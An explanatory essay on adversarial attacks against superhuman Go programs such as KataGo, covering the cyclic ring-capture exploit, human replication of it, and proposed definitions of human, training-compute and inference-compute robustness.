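The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so on a single rating scale the adversary would have to be about 620 points above KataGo and also below the amateur, who has no chance against KataGo.

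Czarnecki and colleagues may still be right that strong players are mostly transitive when they play each other, but that did not protect KataGo.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues next tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's. These win rates are low, but a novice-level player should not win any games against programs that the best humans almost never beat.

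People were better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

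He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, he had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the position so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the attack, explains how other players can do the same. The inner group doesn't need to be able to survive on its own, as long as the ring of the program's stones around it can't break out. The attacker then starts filling the ring's liberties, even if the race looks hopeless, because the program usually plays elsewhere instead of defending. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai, so it is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one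 KataGo network or on moves that only a computer could find.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that Go programs misjudged rings. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, and that all of them made the same error. But these rings are very rare in normal play, and nobody had known that an opponent could produce them reliably. Wang and colleagues did not hear of the weakness until after their adversary had found it.

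## Does the program ever lose where an ordinary human would not?

KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary by failing to protect a ring of stones that someone with a few months' experience might have saved. That seems worse than losing to a stronger player. Tseng and colleagues turned this intuition into a standard they call human robustness. Their motive is practical, since replacing a person with a system that fails only where people would fail too creates no new weaknesses for an attacker to use.

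A system *S* is human-robust in an environment *E* if there is no point at which an omniscient observer could ask *H*, a human with ordinary skill at the task, to make some of the decisions instead, and *H*, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than *S* would alone.

In Go, *S* is the program with a given amount of search, *E* is the set of opponents it might face, and each decision is a move. A failure at one move against one opponent is enough to show that the program fails, but showing that it passes would require ruling out failure at every move against every opponent in *E*.

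Tseng and colleagues also give a looser definition, under which a system is human-robust if it does better in its worst case than people do on average. A program that loses every game to a much stronger machine fails the looser definition, but it can still meet the exact one if no ordinary person could have done better in its place.

### What each condition is for

The idea of ordinary skill comes from patent law, which judges whether an invention was obvious by imagining a "person having ordinary skill in the art", someone with normal knowledge of the field who is no genius. The test needs a set skill level because the verdict depends on which human is chosen. Someone who had never seen a Go board would save none of the games the program loses, so every program would pass. A professional who had spent a year studying one program's errors might fail it for mistakes that nobody else would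 notice. Researchers can also choose a different level and speak of amateur, professional or world-champion robustness.

The test includes an observer because *H* would not know when to step in. An amateur watching a superhuman program would have little reason to interrupt while the program's evaluation still showed it winning. Without an observer, *H* could do better than the program only by predicting its failures or outplaying it for the whole game. Hardly any superhuman program would fail such a test, however badly it blundered. In practice, researchers can do the observer's job afterward by reviewing the game to find the critical move.

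The observer tells *H* when to play but not what will happen next. With that knowledge, *H* could avoid traps that no human would have seen coming, such as one that took 40 moves to close, and almost any lost game would then count against the program.

A person called in at move 189 can still guess that something on the board is urgent. People solving chess puzzles have a similar hint, which helps them find moves they would miss in a real game. An experimenter could reduce this effect by also calling people in when nothing is wrong.

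The word "consistently" rules out luck. Suppose two moves look equally reasonable, only one of them wins, and the program always plays the other. People who guessed would win half the time, but only by chance, while the program would never win. Tseng and colleagues don't specify how often *H* has to succeed. A higher required rate makes it easier for the program to pass.

People can also do the right thing every time for a bad reason, so *H* must succeed intentionally. Some beginners rush to capture stones the opponent cannot save. Stronger players consider this a waste of moves, but it can stop an adversary from using those stones later, as the cyclic attack does. Beginners lose this protection as they improve, so Tseng and colleagues do not require the program to match it. Dropping the requirement of intentional success would make the standard stricter.

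Finally, the outcome must be substantially better. Otherwise, any small inaccuracy would count as a failure, and a program that is far ahead might give up a point or two that a careful amateur would have kept. In Go, the obvious threshold is whether *H* would turn a loss into a win. A stricter version could also fail the program if *H* would improve the final margin by more than, say, five points. Tseng and colleagues saw no need for the stricter version, because none of the programs they tested met even the weaker standard.

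### The opponent that resigns to humans

Tseng and colleagues explain why we can't drop *E* and require a program to be human-robust against every possible opponent. An opponent could be much stronger than the program but resign as soon as it detects that a human has taken over. The program would then lose every game it played alone, but its side would win if *H* played a single move, however bad.

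With gray-box access, such an opponent could tell whether it was playing the program without seeing who was at the board. It could run the program's network on each position and look for moves that the program would almost never choose. *H* might not know why the opponent resigned, so one could argue that *H* did not win intentionally. But if someone told *H* about the trick in advance, *H* could use it on purpose.

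An opponent could play perfectly but resign to every human. No program that anyone could feasibly build is human-robust against such an opponent. In Go, even a perfect program would lose to it when playing the losing color, while an ordinary human would win.

The verdict therefore depends on which opponents *E* includes. For Go, Tseng and colleagues include those that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power and gray-box access to the victim program. The limit on computing power doesn't by itself exclude the resigning opponent, because someone could take another strong Go program, give it a hundred times as much search as the victim, and add a few lines of code that make it resign. Researchers have to exclude such cases by judgment, as Tseng and colleagues do when they call them pathological.

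### Saving the ring

The cyclic adversary plays the same way against every opponent, so it is not pathological, and it took far less computing to train than KataGo did. KataGo therefore failed the test at move 189 of the game the Go expert analyzed, when it missed easy moves that would have saved the ring.

Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur facing later versions of the attack should capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. In this simplified position, Black (B) is to play, the right-hand column is the edge of the board, and White's outer stones are safe.

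```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B .
W B W . W B .
W B W W . B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The ring has three liberties, the two empty points on the right edge and one at the lower right of the inner area. The inner white group has two, that lower-right point and the one at its center. Black plays the lower-right point, which leaves the white group in atari. White cannot add liberties, so it fills one of the points on the edge. Black then plays in the center and captures all seven white stones, and the ring is safe.

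If Black plays elsewhere instead, White fills a point on the edge and Black is one move too slow. A player only has to notice that the ring is in a race and count liberties, which doesn't require deep reading.

Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur can find the right defense against their attacks nearly 100% of the time, because the inner groups have few liberties and no way to escape. They conclude that all the defended networks they tested also lose where an ordinary human would not.

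### How the verdict depends on the human and the opponents

The pass attack is harder to judge. An amateur who knew the Tromp-Taylor rules would have captured the adversary's weak stones before passing. An amateur used to club games might well have passed as early as KataGo did. Whether KataGo failed the test depends on whether ordinary skill includes knowing how computers score the game. The Go players who dismissed the attack as a technicality were in effect comparing KataGo with a human who didn't know those scoring rules.

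The choice of opponents matters just as much. If *E* had contained only human players and other Go programs as they were in early 2022, KataGo at full strength might have passed, since nobody was known to be building rings on purpose. The same network failed against the cyclic adversary once that existed. The strength of a claim that a program is human-robust therefore depends on which opponents *E* contains, and "a reasonable amount of computing" leaves that vague until someone specifies the amount.

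### Mistakes that no human could correct

Comparing the program with a human can also miss some flaws. Suppose an adversary wins every game by steering the program into races for liberties that are too long for any person to work out. *H* could do better only by luck, so the program passes the test even though it has a specific flaw that makes it lose every time.

In many positions, even the best players can't tell which move is best. Lantz, in *go lives*, interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. In Morse's opinion, Shin can calculate sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo, but he can't reliably judge the results. He may work out two very different continuations that each leave him winning by seven to nine points, and have no way to tell which is better. An ordinary player would be even less able to tell.

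Researchers can check whether *H* did better even if they don't understand the position. They can finish the game from the same point with and without *H*'s moves and compare the results. But this comparison will not reveal some of the program's mistakes, because *H* would make them too.

So a program can be human-robust and still lose to a stronger machine, and it can also be unbeatable in the game-theoretic sense without being human-robust. In rock-paper-scissors, any person would soon notice an opponent who plays rock every time and switch to paper, while the equilibrium player would keep breaking even. Similarly, Takizawa's Othello program may settle for a draw after a blunder that a human could have punished.

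### Confident mistakes in image recognition

Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a related standard for image classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). In their contest, defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers look for images that fool it. Most earlier research limited attackers to small changes to an existing picture, but here they can use any image that is unambiguous to people. The classifier fails if it gives such an image the wrong label with high confidence. It may decline to answer when it is unsure, but it still has to label most ordinary images.

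Both standards count something as a failure when people would clearly have got it right, regardless of how far the input is from a normal one. But a classifier's mistake is visible as soon as it gives the label, and almost anyone can recognize a bird, whereas a move in Go may look fine until the ring dies a hundred moves later, and recognizing the danger takes some skill. Tseng and colleagues therefore need to specify what kind of human they mean and compare final outcomes.

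A Go program can't decline to answer. It can pass, but passing is a move and can lose the game. Human robustness also doesn't depend on the program's confidence. KataGo was wrongly certain about the ring, which would count as a confident mistake, but a program that rated its chances at 50% and then missed the same simple rescue would also fail Tseng and colleagues' test.

Their definition also covers image classifiers. They think classifiers are probably not human-robust if tiny changes to natural images can fool them, since people seem mostly unaffected by such changes. Researchers are still investigating whether people really are mostly unaffected.

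### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He started with two black stones on the board before KataGo, as White, made its first move. A PC Gamer headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap and made the result sound like a win on equal terms.

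The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported the time limits, and Morse gave the komi in his interview with Lantz:

| | Shin Jin-seo (Black) | KataGo (White) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Two stones at the start | Komi of 0.5 points |
| Thinking time | Five hours, then 30 seconds per move | 20 seconds per move |
| Thinking during the opponent's turn | Allowed | Switched off |

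羊城晚报 valued the two-stone handicap at about 17 points, and Morse valued it at about 18. Morse also says the organizers turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. An automatically generated DoNews item, *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards. If that is right, 20 seconds was enough for far more than the roughly 64 visits KataGo needs for superhuman play.

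Shin lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves, as the Korean reporter 이 wrote in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). Morse thinks an odd third move by KataGo unsettled Shin. Shin played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the center, which he lost.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. He chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills much of a corner, leaving less of the board for the stronger player to catch up on. Morse believes KataGo's evaluation overestimated how hard the sequence would be for Shin because it did not account for the possibility that he had memorized the answers, which he had originally learned from KataGo. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026) credited this win to a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights.

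This was partly a plan aimed at a particular opponent. The Korean journalist 정, in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026), reported that Shin had spent more than a month preparing his strategy for the second game. But the plan does not look like the kind of exploit Wang and colleagues found. If the two stones were worth 18 points, KataGo made up about 13 of them in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third. It outplayed the best human in the world both times, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. Nothing suggests that an ordinary amateur could have taken over from KataGo at any point and reliably won.

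Shin's general strength is enough to explain why he can beat both ordinary players and, with a handicap, KataGo, so his wins don't suggest a failure of transitivity. By contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, could give a KataGo-based program a nine-stone handicap and still win with the cyclic attack.

Still, Shin won more games than you would expect from past results. Morse says that Fine Art, another leading program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. But Shin is much stronger than the average professional, and he had hours to think, while those casual games usually allow one minute per move. The restrictions on KataGo probably helped him too. The match is evidence about the size of the gap between KataGo and the best humans, which may be smaller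 than many people assumed.

### Ke Jie on playing the fool

A month later, Ke Jie, another champion, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool. The only source here for his remarks is a self-published article on the Chinese news platform 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). According to the article, Ke said that researchers had first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. The player makes messy moves, and the program follows along and is gradually worn down. Ke said this could work even after giving the program nine stones, and that it relied on a bug rather than real strength.

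The article does not name the cyclic attack, but the weak programs, the human imitators and the nine stones all match it. Ke's description leaves out the ring, which is the important part because bad moves alone won't beat KataGo at superhuman settings. If the players Ke had in mind won by capturing a ring, the program failed the test of human robustness.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. He may be right, since several later programs trained by self-play have the same weakness, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't test his claim.

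## How much computing does it take to train an opponent that wins?

Comparing a program with human players can show that a mistake is bad, but not how hard it is for an attacker to find. A flaw that takes a large computing cluster a year to uncover is less worrying than one somebody could find over a weekend on a desktop. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose another standard, training-compute robustness, which is the least computing an attacker needs to train an opponent that wins.

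### The definition

In symbols, the *p*-level training-compute robustness of a victim *π* is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \text{cost}(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad w(\pi_t, \pi) \geq 1 - p \;\text{ and }\; I(\pi_t) \leq I(\pi)$$

Here *π* is the victim's network with a fixed amount of search, and *I(π)* is the computing it uses per move. *𝒯* is a set of training schemes, including different attack algorithms and different settings of the same algorithm. Each scheme *t* uses an amount of computing *cost(t)* and produces an adversary *π_t*, which wins a fraction *w(π_t, π)* of its games against the victim.

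*p* is the largest share of games that the victim may still win. The 50% level is the computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least half its games, and the 3% level is the computing needed for one that wins at least 97%. An adversary that wins at least 97% of its games also wins at least half, so the computing needed can only stay the same or rise as *p* falls.

The condition on *I* limits the adversary to as much computing per move as the victim uses. Without it, an attacker could train a mediocre network with little computing and win by letting it search a thousand times as long as the victim does.

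Tseng and colleagues also define a relative version, which divides *R_p* by the computing used to train the victim. The absolute figure is more useful for judging whether an attacker has enough computing for the attack, and the relative one for comparing the attacker's effort with the defender's. But the relative figure can overstate the robustness of a victim trained with little computing. They trained one network from scratch for only 563 GPU-days, and their adversary against it took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% as much. For KataGo the corresponding figure is about 10%. The network's figure is about 46 times as high because its training used much less computing, so the difference doesn't mean that it is 46 times as robust.

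### Bounds that need no experiment

Anyone who repeats the victim's training should end up with a player about as good as the victim. This player wins about half its games against the victim and uses the same computing per move, so it satisfies both conditions at the 50% level. The computing needed to reach the 50% level is therefore never more than was used to train the victim, and the relative version is never higher than 1.

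An attacker with white-box access can play a copy of the victim against it, so reaching the 50% level requires no training. This doesn't show how much computing the 3% level requires, because the copy wins only half its games.

Ordinary self-play gives an upper bound at every level. An attacker can train a normal Go program until it beats the victim 97% of the time, so the computing needed at the 3% level is at most what that training uses. If the program stops improving before it reaches that win rate, the bound is infinite. The definition therefore covers opponents that win by playing better Go as well as those that exploit a flaw.

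For example, the first KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo but took about a fiftieth as much computing to train. ELF OpenGo's relative robustness at the 50% level was therefore at most about 2%, even though nobody had trained KataGo to exploit it. By this measure, an unchanged network becomes less robust whenever somebody invents a more efficient way to train Go programs. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call a program like KataGo an attack, but the definition counts it as one.

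Every successful attack gives an upper bound on *R_p*, because the minimum cannot exceed the computing that attack used. Experiments can therefore show that a program takes little computing to beat. A failed attack gives no bound, because *𝒯* contains countless schemes that nobody has tried, so no number of experiments can show that beating a program takes a lot of computing. (For exploitability, a successful attack gives a lower bound instead.)

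### What the original attack cost

Wang and colleagues used 2,223 GPU-days to train the cyclic adversary, or about six years on a single V100. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its victim, the 2022 KataGo network, took 21,681 GPU-days to train. By that estimate, the adversary needed about 10% as much computing as the network it beat.

Earlier versions of the same adversary give tighter bounds at some levels. These are the results against KataGo with the passing patch and 4,096 visits:

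| Adversary's training so far (GPU-days) | Share of the victim's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 5.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 10.3% | 95.7% |

So at the 50% level, KataGo's relative robustness is at most 3.5% rather than 10%. The last 1,017 GPU-days of training raised the win rate at this setting by less than two percentage points, but during that time training also moved on to victims with much more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

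Games against a searching victim take a lot of computing, mainly because the attacker has to run the victim's much larger network. At 4,096 visits, a KataGo move takes roughly 13 times as much computing as an adversary move, ignoring any reuse of earlier evaluations. At 131,072 visits, it takes more than 400 times as much. The adversary needed about 1 million training games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million KataGo had played, but the attack used 10% as much computing as KataGo's training.

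Wang and colleagues originally estimated that training the attack took 14% as much compute as training its victim, KataGo. They put KataGo's training at 15,881 GPU-days at least, because they counted all its training data at the rate for the earlier data, although they assumed the later data took more compute to produce. Tseng and colleagues allowed for the larger networks and deeper searches that KataGo used later on. This raised the estimate for KataGo by more than a third, so the same attack came to a smaller percentage of the victim's compute.

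### What the total leaves out

Many attacks start from an existing adversary rather than from random weights. Tseng and colleagues count the compute used to train that adversary in their totals. One of their later attacks took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train its victim, but only 293 of those GPU-days, or 0.7% of the victim's compute, were new training. The higher figure is a fair estimate for someone starting from scratch, while the lower one is closer to what the next attacker will need if they can get the earlier adversary.

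The totals leave out failed runs. The 2,223 GPU-days do not include the 20 that Wang and colleagues spent on the pass attack, or a side run, started from an early KataGo network, whose adversary exploited the passing patch but lost to unpatched KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also correct for some of their own mistakes. One run used 703 GPU-days because of a poorly chosen setting, and they recorded it as 238, their estimate of what it would have used with a better one.

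An estimate of the minimum compute needed to train a winning adversary can leave out failed attempts, because the method that uses the least compute works the first time. An attacker who doesn't already know that method will need more. If each attempt takes 2,223 GPU-days and has a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) of working, one success takes about 8,900 GPU-days on average.

An attacker who has downloaded KataGo does all the computing for training, including the victim's moves. If the victim runs on a company's server, the company computes those moves, and it can also charge for games or limit them. With a limit of 100 games a day, a million training games would take about 27 years.

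The definition also leaves out human effort. Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then beat KataGo without training a program of his own. Simple hand-written programs need no training either. Wang and colleagues tested one that plays random legal moves as close as possible to the edge of the board. Playing White, it won 45% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search. None of their hand-written attacks worked well once KataGo had at least four visits, but someone who understands a program's weakness might write a better one.

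### Does the adversary stay within its budget?

The adversary makes 600 visits per move. Against a victim that makes fewer, this count overstates the adversary's advantage in computing. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about 300 of the 600 visits run the victim's network and the rest run the adversary's much smaller one, so an adversary move takes about as much computing as 300 victim visits.

The adversary is therefore well within the limit when it plays KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo plays without search, the adversary uses about 300 times KataGo's budget, so strictly speaking its 100% win rate in that setting gives no bound on training-compute robustness.

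There is good evidence that the adversaries do not win by searching more than their victims. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the original adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 did not help. Tseng and colleagues also reduced the search of three later adversaries while keeping their victims at 512 visits. With 64 visits, the adversaries won 55% to 91% of games, and without any search they won 13% to 29%.

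### Why the cost is hard to predict

For its first few hundred GPU-days, the original adversary made little progress against KataGo with search. Then it found a strategy that worked, and its win rate shot up. In the comments on the post by Gleave and colleagues, a team member recalled that they had doubted their method could beat the patched KataGo and had considered canceling the run. They let it continue because they had idle GPUs, and the jump came a few days later.

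If they had canceled it, several hundred GPU-days of failed training could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the patch worked. Expert opinion would not have corrected the mistake. According to the same comment, about half the people who gave an opinion at the start of the project thought such a weakness was extremely unlikely to turn up, and the other half thought it obviously existed. Both groups were usually very confident.

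Wang and colleagues found that their adversary was gradually losing by less before it began to win against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which may have been an early sign of success. But they observed this in one run, after the fact, and a shrinking margin could also level off before an adversary wins any games. When a later adversary's progress stalled after about 1,400 GPU-days, Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump.

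An adversary's starting point also matters, and starting with a strong player does not always help. Tseng and colleagues started an adversary as a copy of the KataGo network it was meant to beat, which already played superhuman Go. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly been improving, though it might have improved with more training. An attacker can reach a 50% win rate without any training by copying the victim, but may have no easy way to get from there to 97%.

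### How a few attempts can miss the best attack

A study from another area suggests how far off the bounds might be. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested programs that control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker. The attacker in these tests slightly distorts what the program observes, rather than playing against it in a game, and has to learn which distortions do the most harm.

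Andam and colleagues trained six defenses and tested each against the same 432 combinations of training settings for one learned attack. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defense, about 22, were mostly not among the strongest 5% against another. An evaluator who reuses the settings that broke the last system may therefore conclude that the new one is robust when it isn't.

Trying a few settings at random is only slightly safer. If 5% of configurations are strong, seven random picks have about a 70% chance of missing all of them (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). With 56 picks, that chance drops to about 6%. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations with a different attack, and none found anything stronger than the full search had, though the larger ones came close.

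Earlier studies in this area used about 30 to 200 attackers per program, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328. Nobody could do this for Go with the computing that attacks now require. Repeating the original cyclic attack with 432 configurations would take about 960,000 GPU-days, or 44 times what it took to train KataGo. The Go researchers have tried only a few configurations, so an attack that needs much less computing could easily exist. Andam and colleagues studied control tasks, though, which are very different from Go, and we can't estimate from their results how much less it would need.

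### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also measure security by the work an attacker has to do, sometimes called the work factor. A cipher with 128-bit security should take about 2^128 steps to break, while 2,223 GPU-days at a V100's top speed comes to about 2^74 arithmetic operations. Steps and arithmetic operations aren't the same unit, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

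A security level, like the estimate of the computing needed to attack KataGo, is based on the best known attack, and a better one could lower it. But security levels have more evidence behind them. Specialists have spent decades trying to break the standard ciphers, and they publish what they find. Many other schemes have a proof, called a reduction, that any method of breaking the scheme could also be used to solve a well-studied mathematical problem believed to be hard. Designers can also usually adjust how hard a scheme is to break. Each extra bit in a good cipher's key doubles the work of guessing the key but adds very little to the work of using it.

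No known argument shows that beating a trained network such as KataGo requires solving a hard problem, or that some change to its training would double the computing an attacker needs. To win half the games, an attacker never needs more computing than the defender used, because the attacker can repeat the defender's training.

An attacker can also make gradual progress against a Go program. The cyclic adversary learned from lost games and practiced on weaker versions of KataGo before facing the full one. But an attacker trying to break a well-designed cipher can't tell when they are getting close, because a key with one wrong bit produces output as useless as a random guess would.

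Cryptography often achieves things that would be impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing, such as securely encrypting a long message with a short key. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could similarly be safe from every attacker with realistic resources, even though inputs that fool it exist.

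They showed that it can, at least for a task they built for the purpose. Their construction starts with a classifier that an attacker can fool by changing a few parts of the input. It then adds a digital signature to each genuine input, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier checks the signature first, and if it doesn't match the input, the classifier reports tampering instead of giving a label.

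An attacker who changes the input now has to forge a signature for the changed version. With unlimited computing, they could try every possible signature until one worked, so inputs that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker with realistic resources can't find them without breaking the signature scheme. In the full construction, every input comes with its own key for checking the signature. Garg and colleagues encode that key so that an attacker would have to change a large part of the input to substitute their own key.

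They also constructed a task where the classifier must always give an answer. Realistic attackers almost never fool it, while an unlimited attacker can make it wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Conversely, they proved that whenever a classifier is safer against realistic attackers than against unlimited ones, under some technical conditions, there must be problems that are easy to generate and nearly always have a solution, but that no efficient algorithm can solve. This kind of protection therefore always depends on computational hardness. Garg and colleagues left open whether it is possible for natural tasks such as recognizing images.

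Signatures seem unlikely to protect a Go program. They work because someone trustworthy signs the genuine inputs, but in Go the opponent plays half the moves. Every legal move is a genuine input, even one that sets a trap, and the program has to respond to it.

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a highly robust classifier exists. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn that task. Nobody has shown that Go is like this, but if it were, robust programs would exist and no practical amount of training would find one.

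The known results about the difficulty of Go concern finding perfect play on boards of any size. Beating one imperfect program may be far easier, so these results do not establish how much computing it takes. A commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues sketched the kind of theorem that would address the question. It would state how large an advantage an attacker gets from being able to simulate the opponent in a class of difficult games, but the commenter left the size of that advantage blank.

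## Can the program search its way out of unfamiliar positions?

KataGo's network is wrong about rings, but KataGo also searches ahead before choosing a move. When the network misjudges an unfamiliar position, the search might still find the right move by playing the position out until the mistake becomes obvious. This worked against the pass attack, where the search had to look only two moves ahead to reach a final score. The cyclic attack is harder to counter this way because the capture comes several moves after the mistake.

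Tseng and colleagues base their third definition of robustness on this hope. Under it, a robust program should be able to correct its own mistakes if it has enough time to check its work. They call this definition more speculative than the other two.

### The definition and its baseline

A program's inference-compute robustness against an adversary is how quickly its win rate rises as it uses more computing per move. ("Inference" means running a trained network.) Tseng and colleagues measure a program's overall inference-compute robustness by the slowest rise in win rate across all the adversaries in the threat model.

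The definition leaves the units open. Visit counts in these experiments run from one to ten million, so a natural choice is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in search:

$$r = \frac{w(n_2) - w(n_1)}{\log_{10}(n_2 / n_1)}$$

Here *w(n)* is the victim's win rate, in percent, when it makes *n* visits per move, while the adversary's own search stays the same.

Tseng and colleagues judge whether a rate is fast or slow by comparing it with a baseline, in which the program plays a copy of itself whose search budget is fixed. When both have the same budget, each wins half the games. As the program gets more search, the copy wins less often. If the copy counts as a possible adversary, the program's slowest improvement against any adversary can't be faster than its improvement against the copy, so the baseline is an upper bound on the program's inference-compute robustness.

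Tseng and colleagues plot each opponent's win rate against the victim's visits, a measure of how much it searches. One opponent is a copy of the victim. Where an adversary's curve lies above the copy's, the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat itself, which is a bad sign if the adversary plays Go like a novice. Every defended network they tested showed this pattern against the strongest adversaries.

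### KataGo at ten million visits

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search and kept the adversary at 600 visits, the adversary still won 82% of games with KataGo at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold lowered the adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points, or between 7 and 8 points per tenfold increase. The win rate of Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero fell at a similar pace, from 90% without search to 65% at 800 visits.

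As a rough baseline, Wang and colleagues estimate in the same paper that increasing an earlier KataGo network's search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points, or about 490 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a program would win 94% of its games against a copy that searches one-tenth as much.

| KataGo's visits per move | Win rate of a copy fixed at 4,096 visits (estimated) | Win rate of the cyclic adversary (measured) |
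|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 82% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 72% |

The estimates for the copy assume that KataGo keeps gaining strength at the same rate up to ten million visits, but its gains may shrink. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gained 469 Elo points when its search went from 100 to 1,000 positions per move, 189 from the next tenfold increase and 137 from the one after that. Even if KataGo gained only 137 points from each tenfold increase, the copy would win 6% or 7% of games at ten million visits, so the adversary would still be far above the baseline.

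The measured figures are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. They also ran that search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish in a reasonable time. Each thread picks a line to explore before the others have finished, so the program tends to play worse than it would with the same number of visits made one at a time.

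These problems hardly matter in practice, because nobody plays with this much search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so a game in which KataGo makes 150 moves would last over six days. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move when it beat four top professionals.

### Why the search misses the danger

The search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. If the policy and value outputs are wrong in the same way, most of the extra visits go to lines that repeat the error.

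Suppose Black's ring will die unless Black defends it now. In this example, with invented numbers, the network gives Black a value of 0.99 in every position until White captures the ring. White needs three attacking moves, and the policy output gives each a probability of 5%. While all the values are equal, the search formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. If Black keeps playing elsewhere, about one visit in 20 follows White's first attacking move, one in 400 follows the first two, and one in 8,000 follows all three. A search of 4,096 visits may well end before reaching the capture. If White needs a fourth attacking move, only about one visit in 160,000 follows all four.

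Finding the capture once barely changes the search's estimate. If Black's favorite move has an average of 0.99 over 5,000 visits and the next visit returns 0.01, the average drops only to 0.9898. The search then starts to favor White's attack in that line, and the average gradually falls. But Black may have 50 other moves that ignore the ring, each still valued at 0.99. The basic search formula doesn't apply what it finds under one move to the others, so the search has to find the same capture again under each. At 8,000 visits per move, that takes 400,000 visits before the defending move stands out. If the attack needs a fourth move, the total rises to 8 million. KataGo's real search has refinements that this example leaves out, but it still depends on the network.

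A person avoids all this work by counting the liberties of the ring and of the group inside it, because one count covers every move that ignores the ring.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that shows the same contrast. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can win by following one rule, connecting two groups whenever White plays between them. The position is trivial for a person, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. The researchers suspect this happens because Black has to follow the rule over many moves without a mistake. A search cannot represent the rule, so it has to check the lines of play one by one.

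### How much search the right move takes

With more search, KataGo might lose to an adversary less often because it builds fewer rings, rather than because it judges them better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, but is no better at recognizing it.

To separate the two, their Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. The team then varied the search and checked whether KataGo's top choice was a winning move. They did the same for six positions with especially short traps, where KataGo loses its ring three moves after the mistake.

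| Visits | Ten positions: winning move found | Six short traps: winning move found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
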